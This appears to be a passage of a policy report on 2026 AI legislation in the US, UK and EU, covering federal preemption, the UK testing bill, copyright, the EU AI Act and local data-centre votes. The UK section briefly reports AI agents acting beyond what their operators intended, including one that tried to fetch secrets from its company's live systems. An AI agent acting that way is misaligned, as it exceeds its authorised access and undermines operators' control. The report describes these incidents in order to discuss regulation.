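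Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent body has confirmed it. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

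Those figures support a broad override better than they support Section 9. They count state AI bills of every kind, but the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act name only three state laws as its targets. Those laws are so similar that a developer could already meet many of their requirements with the same plan. Their different deadlines and audit rules add some compliance costs, but much less than 131 unrelated laws would.

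A more persuasive argument is that accepting preemption might secure a stronger safety rule than any state has passed. The FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which none of the three state laws does. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers as well as safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. Even Fiefia, who continued to oppose broad preemption, said in the December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Section 9 comes fairly close to that division.

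Opponents doubt that Congress will keep its rules up to date. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", Fiefia said of the time-limited freeze in the June draft. Section 9 has no time limit, which makes his objection stronger, because states would have to wait for Congress to change the law. California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened within the law's first year. A federal law could have a similar gap, and no state would be allowed to fill it.

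The federal government might also neglect its own rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, a political appointee would oversee the licensing of auditors and could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If an administration licensed few auditors or set weak minimum requirements, states could not substitute their own. Biden's reporting rule ended on the first day of the next presidency. A statute would be harder to undo. The bill would also give some protection against neglect by letting state attorneys general sue developers for breaking the federal rules, although it would not let them demand better ones.

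Butler argued that Congress should instead create consistency by matching the strongest state protections nationally, with courts resolving any direct conflict under ordinary law. Companies might then follow one standard in practice because few states would need to exceed it. But states could still add duties, so companies would have no guarantee that the single standard would last.

### Floor preemption and the next Congress

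Trahan moved towards Butler's position after Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The outline therefore removes most of what industry would gain from Section 9.

Deciding which law is more protective may be difficult. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. If the final federal deadline were longer than 72 hours, New York's law would require faster reporting but cover fewer loss-of-control incidents. A court could compare the laws as a whole, or keep New York's deadline and replace its definition. Trahan had not released the full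 text by the end of November.

Her revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a House vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors must reintroduce it.

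The election strengthens supporters of floor preemption, but passing a law will still be difficult. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says Congress is far less likely than before to preempt state AI laws, but that deadlock is a real possibility. It suggests that AI rules might have to be attached to a bill that Congress must pass, such as the annual defence bill. Supporters of preemption tried this without success in 2025.

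Cantwell, who worked with Blackburn to write the amendment against the 2025 moratorium, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her framework would require enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. She and Trahan therefore agree on much of what a safety rule should require. A bill that leaves stronger state laws in place may satisfy them both, but Republicans like Obernolte had accepted the audits in exchange for uniform rules, and such a bill would give them little uniformity.

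At the December debate, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be. Without a comprehensive federal law, developers will have to comply with New York's law from January 2027 and Illinois's audit requirement from 2028, unless a court blocks those measures.

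## The British AI bill and the copyright dispute

A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, without the bargaining that the FRONTIER Act needs in Congress. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create them. Ministers first tied the planned bill to a dispute over whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission, and later put powers to test models into a bill on cyber security.

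### The plan for a short bill

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, hosted by the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, leading AI companies had already accepted that governments should test new models before release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to run the tests. But a company could still refuse, or hand over a model too late for the testers to learn much.

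Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would make the voluntary agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government never published a draft, so it never publicly specified how early a company would have to provide a model, the penalty for refusing, or whether a bad test result would stop a release. If a bad result had no consequences, the rule would have required much less than California's SB 1047.

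Ministers had reason to expect such a narrow bill to pass easily. It would have applied to a handful of companies, most of them American, and left ordinary businesses alone. The plan did not cover the material companies used to train their models.

### Permission to train

Developers copy huge numbers of texts, pictures and recordings to train AI models. In Britain, copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. An exception introduced in 2014 lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. AI companies wanted a wider exception.

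In December 2024 the government opened a consultation with four options. The government could leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, allow all data mining, or allow data mining unless the owner had opted out. Ministers preferred the opt-out, which resembled the European Union's rule, and proposed to combine it with some requirement for developers to disclose their sources.

The choice between a licence and an opt-out determines who has to act first. Suppose a photographer sells a picture to a magazine and other websites repost it. If the law requires a licence, a developer must find her and agree a price. With an opt-out, the developer may use the picture unless she has reserved her rights in a form its software can read, and she may have no control over the sites that reposted it.

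Ministers argued that legal uncertainty was hurting both industries and that developers would train their models abroad if Britain insisted on licences. Getty Images' lawsuit against the AI company Stability AI gave the second argument some support. Getty could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, so it dropped its main claim about training before the High Court ruled in November 2025. Artists could instead conclude from the case that owners cannot enforce their rights without knowing what a developer copied and where.

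The consultation went badly for the government. It received about 11,500 responses. Among those who used the online form, 88% wanted licences to be required in every case and only 3% chose the opt-out. Respondents were self-selected, so these figures are poor evidence of national opinion, but they showed ministers how well organised the opposition was.

### Kidron's amendments to the data bill

Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, used the Data (Use and Access) Bill to press the artists' case. The bill covered subjects such as customer data sharing, digital identity checks and a national map of underground pipes and cables. As introduced, it did not address the use of copyrighted work to train AI. In January 2025 the Lords voted 145 to 126 to add her amendments on copyright and transparency, but the government used its Commons majority to remove them.

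In May Kidron proposed a new version that would have required ministers to make regulations forcing developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used. It would not have settled whether owners had to opt out. It was meant to help owners sue or negotiate a fee, which a novelist cannot do if she does not know that a company has copied her books.

A bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text. The Lords backed versions of Kidron's amendment on 12 May, 19 May, 2 June and 4 June, each time by a majority of more than 100, and the Commons kept sending the bill back without it. She had to reword the amendment each round because a bill normally fails if both Houses insist on their positions without offering an alternative. More than 400 musicians, writers and other public figures, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, supported her in an open letter, which drew far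 more attention to the data bill than its provisions on pipes and identity checks had.

The government replied that Kidron had chosen the wrong bill. It wanted to deal with transparency, licensing and any exception for training together, after studying the consultation. The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law on 19 June as the Data (Use and Access) Act. The Act imposed no duty to disclose training material, but it required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

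Kidron tried to bundle a disclosure duty with the data bill, but she was not trying to destroy the bill. She used it because ministers wanted it passed and might accept the duty to end the delay. They preferred to wait, so the data provisions survived and the disclosure duty failed in that bill.

### How copyright joined the testing bill

In June 2025, as the argument over the data bill was ending, ministers dropped the short testing bill, which did not yet exist in writing, in favour of a "comprehensive" one that would also cover copyright. The government, not Kidron, connected copyright to the testing legislation.

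One likely reason is that ministers had spent months telling the Lords that copyright belonged in some other law and now had to say which one. A bill about AI was the obvious answer. A short bill might also have run into the same trouble as the data bill, since no party has a majority in the Lords and an amendment about training material would have been easier to justify in an AI bill than in one about customer data. By including copyright from the start, ministers could at least write the first draft of the compromise themselves.

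They may also have hoped to attract support, since people who wanted payment for artists would have had a reason to defend a bill on testing, and safety campaigners a reason to accept a settlement on copyright. The electoral college gained votes at the Constitutional Convention in a similar way. But the delegates in 1787 had an agreed text to vote on, whereas the British government had no position on copyright that either the artists or the AI companies would accept.

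Because the government combined the two subjects, rules on testing AI models had to wait for a decision on copyright. The government could have drafted a duty to submit models for testing without deciding whether photographers must opt out of having their work used for training. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon works the same way whether or not the developer paid for its training material. Rules on either subject would require the same secretive companies to disclose more about their models. That is a reason for one department to work on both, but a weak reason to delay one until the other is ready.

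When the report on copyright was due in March 2026, ministers put off the decision. They no longer preferred the opt-out but had not chosen a replacement. Reports then suggested that the AI bill would be delayed until 2027. Plans to make companies submit to testing before release lapsed during Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister.

### A cyber security bill already in Parliament

The next opportunity came with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced for other reasons in November 2025. The bill updates the country's only cyber rules that apply across several sectors. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24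 hours.

Members of both Houses tried to use it for AI before the government did. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch", which he described in *Alex Sobel's amendment* as "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems in it, during an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises. Their operators could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court.

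Eleven MPs supported Sobel's amendment, including John McDonnell from Labour's left and two Conservatives, George Freeman and Desmond Swayne. This mix suggests that the danger from advanced AI was not yet identified with one party in Britain. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, backed the amendment, but the government did not. Sobel's separate bill to prohibit superintelligence faced the same obstacle, since a backbench bill rarely becomes law unless ministers give it parliamentary time.

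Kidron also returned to the subject with an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), that would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. It was a probing amendment, intended to make the government explain whether the bill covered chatbots. Lord Tarassenko proposed giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and Lord Birt wanted a single cyber regulator. Mondaq reports that the government rejected a single regulator and proposed 64 amendments of its own.

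### The Burnham government's clause

The summer's AI break-ins gave ministers a stronger reason to act. In a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, described agents that had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). The incidents he listed included one at the AI Security Institute itself. He announced no bill on frontier models. A few days earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, an idea similar to Sobel's.

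Andy Burnham had by then replaced Starmer and given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Britain's early laws on child labour had achieved little until it appointed factory inspectors in 1833. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The same day, the government said it would explore strengthening the cyber bill. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the government would also look at how to identify and report near misses, and would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

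The government tabled its clause a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consultation with industry, ministers would make detailed rules under the act, known as secondary legislation.

Accounts differ on how far the clause reaches. Smith reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and order developers to run tests, with sanctions for those that refuse. The bill would apply to a developer anywhere in the world that counted as a critical supplier, a business on which an essential service depends. A developer could count as one if a British energy company or data centre used its model. This might happen even if the developer had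 published the model for anyone to download and did not know that the energy company was using it.

Miller, the chief technology officer of the company HelmGuard, describes the clause more narrowly in his opinion article *Cyber security*. He writes that it lets the government gather information when the "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. The government could gather that information through inspections and tests, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the same power. If Miller is right about what triggers it, however, the clause differs greatly from the 2024 plan. The short bill would have had officials examine a model before the public could use it, while the clause would let them investigate after an incident.

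The clause would also not cover failed attempts. Miller says one of HelmGuard's agents tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, the company could choose whether to report the attempt. Miller has a professional interest in closer monitoring of agents, but his example fits the concern about near misses that the government raised in October. California's SB 53 has a similar gap.

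### Was Parliament able to examine it?

Smith complained that the government had introduced a major power over AI "quietly", at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial amendments. She expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it.

The bill's history largely supports her. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that a Commons committee finished its line-by-line examination in February, after receiving about 40 written submissions from organisations including Microsoft, Cloudflare and PauseAI UK. Two Lords committees that check the powers in bills reported in July. None of them could have considered a clause that the government tabled in October. The Commons had passed the bill on 16 June, nearly a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and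 Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that, on the day the bill passed the Commons, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a strategy on the country's reliance on foreign technology.

Smith was wrong about the Commons. The bill had started there, so MPs had to consider whatever the Lords added. They debated the bill with its AI clause in late November but settled little. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked for an example of what the clause would cover, and according to Miller the minister replied that he might have to write to her. If a minister cannot readily give an example of an incident that a power covers, companies will struggle to know when the power applies.

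Parliamentarians who want to change who falls under the power, or what counts as a loss of control, have the most influence while the bill is still before them. The government can answer that the later regulations will supply the detail and that companies will be able to comment on them, but Parliament normally cannot amend secondary legislation, only accept or reject it.

Smith also objected that regulation could leave Britain without access to the best models, since it has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no testing law to cause these delays, which may instead reflect other rules, such as those on personal data, or companies' commercial priorities. The figures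 still give ministers a reason to worry about adding another cause of delay.

The clause had not become law by 1 December. Downing Street said that day that the government "will pass" the bill and would table a further amendment, on whether the new rules should cover government services. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made this question urgent. Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled the attack.

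Burnham also called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluations. Downing Street announced another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but no separate bill to make companies submit their models. Testing before release remained voluntary, as it had been when Labour took office.

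### How much of the delay was due to copyright?

The testing bill was late before the Lords began their long fight over the data bill. Labour sources told The Guardian in February 2025 that ministers had expected to publish it before Christmas, but that it would now not appear before the summer. The sources blamed relations with Washington and the fear of losing investment, not the copyright consultation, which was open at the time.

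Those two causes are hard to separate. That same month Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement, and American companies promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain. A testing duty would have covered many of the companies with money to invest, so ministers would have wanted to wait whether they worried about offending Trump or about losing data centres.

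Fear of acting alone became a weaker excuse after California enacted SB 53 that same month. The largest developers would now have legal duties in their home state, so a British law regulating them would no longer have been unusual. But a British requirement to submit models for government testing would still have gone further, because California did not impose one.

Copyright best explains the bill's delay from June 2025 to March 2026, when the government had formally tied AI regulation to copyright and could not settle the copyright question. Once ministers had postponed that decision, they could have gone back to a short bill on testing, but they let the testing plan lapse. Perhaps they feared that the Lords would add copyright to any AI bill. The simpler explanation is that they had lost interest in imposing the testing duty, for the reasons The Guardian's sources had given a year earlier.

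Separation from the copyright dispute may have been only one reason the cyber clause went from announcement to amendment in a week. A cyber security bill gave members much less excuse to raise the payment of artists, but the clause had other advantages. Ministers already had a bill close to completing its passage, and the Hugging Face break-in had turned a theoretical danger into a recent event. The American position had also changed. Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing in June and an accord with AI companies in September, so a British testing power was less likely to offend him.

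The change of prime minister probably helped the clause more than it delayed the bill. Burnham broke up the technology department that had written the cyber bill, and responsibility passed to a department for digital policy and culture. Such reorganisations usually cause delays, but Narayan had worked on the bill under Starmer and continued under Burnham with more authority. The testing plan had also lapsed before Burnham took over, so his arrival cannot have caused the lapse.

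The copyright dispute therefore seems to have added most of a year to a delay that began with ministers' reluctance to impose testing on American companies. It gave them a respectable reason to wait and made a short bill riskier to introduce. On the survival scale, government testing has moved to another vehicle, which has not yet become law. If the power applies only after an incident, the duty Labour first proposed, to submit a model before its release, is dead unless ministers introduce another bill.

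## Safety and copyright in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union already covered both safety and copyright in one law while British ministers were holding back their testing bill until they could settle copyright. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to respect copyright and developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious dangers. In 2026 a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, combined two less related subjects by postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems and banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

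### Two articles for two groups of companies

The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added them in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Its version would have required all developers of such models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and developers of generative models to also publish a summary of their copyrighted training material. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models, partly to protect European developers. In December, negotiators agreed to keep copyright duties for all general-purpose models but limit the main safety duties to the most powerful ones.

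The table compares the two articles, using the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* and the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

| | Article 53 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All general-purpose models | Only those with "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack |
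| Free, open-source models | Exempt from the documentation duties but not the copyright duties, unless they pose systemic risk | No exemption |

The guide *EU AI Act* gives the threshold for systemic risk as 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A developer of a general-purpose model without systemic risk must have a copyright policy and describe its training material, even if it gives the model away, but Article 55 does not require it to test the model for catastrophic risks.

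The copyright duties were also less contentious than they might have been, because the Union had settled the main question, whether developers need permission to copy works, in 2019. A directive of that year lets developers copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, and Article 53 of the AI Act requires them to identify and respect those reservations. Legislators also kept individual disputes out of the act. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 108*, the Commission's AI Office monitors whether developers have a policy and a summary. An owner who believes a company has copied her work unlawfully still has to go to court.

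Legislators could rewrite the 2019 copyright opt-out without changing the safety duties in Article 55. But they voted on the AI Act as a whole, so a member who could not accept the copyright duties had to vote against the safety duties too. On the survival scale, the copyright duties were enacted intact. The safety duties were enacted but weakened, because Parliament had wanted them to cover every general-purpose model.

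### Who signed the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", without defining either. Thirteen independent experts drafted a voluntary code to explain how companies could comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes three "separately authored" chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter to Article 55.

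A company that follows the code can use it to show that it obeys the law. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to persuade the Commission that it meets them. Signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign any of the chapters. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created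 legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have also not signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said it supported AI safety, but Outlook Business (2025) reports that it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

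If the code had been a single document, xAI would have had to accept copyright commitments it disliked or not sign at all. Dividing it into separate chapters probably secured the company's signature for the safety rules. xAI still has the same legal duties under Article 53, and the Commission requires it to prove compliance by "alternative adequate means", but it avoided a ready-made standard for judging its copyright policy. That choice disadvantaged copyright owners, since a policy the company designs itself may be harder to check.

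This is one company's decision, though. Meta could also have signed the safety chapter alone but did not, so its objections must have gone beyond copyright. The 21 full signatures also do not mean that 21 companies accepted demanding safety rules. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, so signing it required little of the others. A company could have signed the copyright chapter without the safety chapter, but the Commission's list shows none that did.

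### How a delay acquired a ban

The AI Act's high-risk category resembles the one in Colorado's 2024 law. It covers AI used in employment, education, essential services, policing and other sensitive areas, as well as safety components in products such as lifts. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, as were many of the national bodies that would enforce the rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone those duties until standards were available, or December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not ban sexual images.

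The ban followed a scandal involving xAI, the company that had signed only the safety chapter. In late December 2025 xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature, and users of the social network X began using it to undress women and girls in photographs. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group AI Forensics of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. The Commission called the images "clearly illegal" but later confirmed that EU law did not ban the systems that made them.

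Pressure for a ban came from both institutions that had to approve the Omnibus. On 15 January, 57 members of Parliament from the centre-right to the far left asked for one, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The two members leading Parliament's work had left the ban out of their first draft (Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*). The Greens say their amendment added it, and their negotiator Kim van Sparrentak complained in Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* that they "had to push hard against Conservatives".

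Spain proposed the ban in the Council, where national governments vote. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that Ireland and Slovenia supported it. Belgium agreed with the aim but did not want it to delay the Omnibus. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because the talks were running close to the August deadline. The Council nevertheless added the ban on 10 March, and the main groups in Parliament agreed to it the next day.

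The Next Web reports that Germany and Slovakia had joined France and Spain in threatening to block the Omnibus unless it included the ban. The threat had some force because four governments can block a law in the Council if they represent more than 35% of the Union's population, and these four represent about 46%. But Germany was also leading the campaign to free industrial products from parts of the AI Act. The Omnibus offered a chance to do this, so Germany had a lot to lose by blocking it over the ban.

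Parliament voted on the package three times.

| Vote in 2026 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lead committees, 18 March | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| Full Parliament, negotiating position, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Full Parliament, final text, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The ban was in all three texts, so it cannot explain the fall in support between March and June. But it made the package easier to defend to different audiences. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the centre-right negotiator Arba Kokalari welcomed a law that was "pressing the pause button" and reducing red tape. Her liberal colleague Michael McNamara stressed that the law kept the AI Act's structure and outlawed apps that humiliate women. The Greens could claim the ban as a victory while condemning the rest as deregulation.

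The delay would probably have been agreed without the ban. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council had broadly agreed on the new dates by March, and that few people wanted companies to face rules without standards. Talks broke down on 28 April over how the act should treat machinery, medical devices and other products with their own safety laws. Negotiators settled that dispute on 7 May by moving only machinery out of the act's direct scope. If the ban helped, it did so mainly by removing an objection that its supporters had created.

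The ban benefited more from being combined with the delay to the high-risk duties than the delay did. Its supporters could use a bill that was already under discussion and that both institutions wanted to finish before 2 August. A separate proposal would have had to start with the Commission, which was late with its own review of prohibited AI practices. The Omnibus took just over seven months from proposal to adoption and came into force in July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

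Some critics wanted a different kind of law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Union had only gained time.

### Trade pressure from Washington

The American government tied the Union's AI rules to a dispute over trade. Bertuzzi reports that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code of Practice. The accusation was exaggerated, since Meta refused to sign and kept its access to the European market, but the prospect of easier treatment did put some pressure on companies. In November 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that if the Union softened its digital rules, the United States could ease its tariffs on European steel and aluminium, which have nothing to do with the AI Act.

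The Commission published the Omnibus proposal a few days before Lutnick made his offer, so the proposal was not a response to it. American complaints had begun earlier, but so had the European campaign for simpler rules. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces that campaign to October 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and to reports on Europe's weak competitiveness by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. European manufacturers also wanted relief for their own reasons. Germany's Siemens and the Dutch company ASML had asked for the machinery exemption, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

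The Omnibus also fits American demands poorly. It postponed duties that affect European manufacturers and employers as much as American software companies. It left the duties in Article 53 unchanged, although the American government had objected to the code based on them, and it added a ban prompted by an American company's chatbot. Trade pressure may have made the Commission more willing to delay, and American companies that sell high-risk systems benefited. But the late standards and European industry's complaints are enough to explain the delay without trade pressure.

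### The Union's legislative procedure

The AI Act may have survived because of how the Union makes laws, and separating its duties may have had little to do with it. Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text, but no president or governor can then veto it the way Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the Council, it takes at least four governments to block a law of this kind. Parliament has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule. The two institutions bargain mostly in private and then vote on an agreed package, which leaves opponents little chance to split its supporters with a late amendment.

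The Omnibus supports this explanation, because it too combined very different subjects and passed. But large countries can still weaken a law. France, Germany and Italy did not stop the AI Act in 2023, yet the resulting safety duties covered far fewer models than Parliament had proposed. The Commission can also prevent a law by not proposing one. Even where few actors can veto a law, the government may not introduce it. The British government, for example, failed to introduce its testing bill despite having a large majority.

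The procedure best explains why a single opponent could not block the act, but not why the act's supporters stayed united on copyright. The 2019 directive seems a more important reason for this than the separation of the two articles. Legislators had already had the harder argument about permission when they debated the directive, so they could add copyright duties to a safety law fairly easily.

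### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties are still a year or more away. Colorado's legislators postponed a similar law and then replaced it before it took effect, so the European high-risk duties could also change before their new start dates.

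The ban on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its terms, which forbid companies from selling, and anyone from using, a system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

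The ban on AI nudifiers still allows a company to sell an image generator if it has adequate safeguards against such use. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority as saying "This is not a strict prohibition." Soares also found in June that many national authorities lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. Enforcement will be even harder against services based outside the Union. Safeguards can also fail; AI Forensics found that users could get around the restrictions xAI placed on Grok in January.

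The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping the forbidden apps off their services. It did so under an older law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. Legislators had delayed the high-risk rules because companies lacked guidance on how to comply, but they let the ban begin while the Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

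## Jobs, electricity prices and data centres in the 2026 American elections

While European governments were bringing their AI rules into force, many American voters encountered AI through plans to build huge data centres near their homes. These buildings house the computers that train and run AI models. They use large amounts of electricity, and many also need water for cooling. Who should bear those costs became an issue in the elections of November 2026, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. A month later, President Trump signed a law that makes data centres pay more towards their power supply, but Congress had still not passed any of the bills on testing AI models.

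### How data centres became a household issue

A new data centre can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. The utility may have to build power lines for it and then spread the cost over all its customers. If a utility with a million customers spends $100 million on lines for one data centre, each customer's share is $100. The extra demand can also raise the price of electricity itself where supply is tight. WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports that the price of a kilowatt-hour rose by more than 6% in a year and 39% in five years. The five-year period began before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot account for the whole increase, but people whose bills rose while a data centre was being built nearby could easily blame it.

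Isabel Nissley reports in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) that residents worried about noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects, as well as their bills. Business groups answer that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue, and a study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce put investment in the state's data centres at $40 billion through 2030.

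*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, points out that data centres are also a part of AI that people can see. Residents can do something about them because local governments control what companies build on local land. A town in Ohio can refuse a data centre, even though it can't decide how a laboratory in San Francisco tests a model.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. Other trackers counted slightly differently, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a tally of 44 restrictions approved. About half were in Ohio. Some towns banned data centres, while others capped their power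 demand, often at 25 megawatts, or paused construction for a fixed period, such as 180 days.

These results overstate how united the country was, since measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. The measures may also have little effect on AI development. Nissley expects most projects that already have permits to go ahead, and companies can take new ones to other towns. Because the measures dealt with land, electricity and local consent, they don't show what voters think about testing AI models.

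### What the polls asked

In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters considered the subject important to their vote for Congress (23% called it "crucial" and 33% a "major" factor). Accounts differ on what the question covered. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the answers concerned "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. If the question combined the two, the results cannot separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about losing control of AI.

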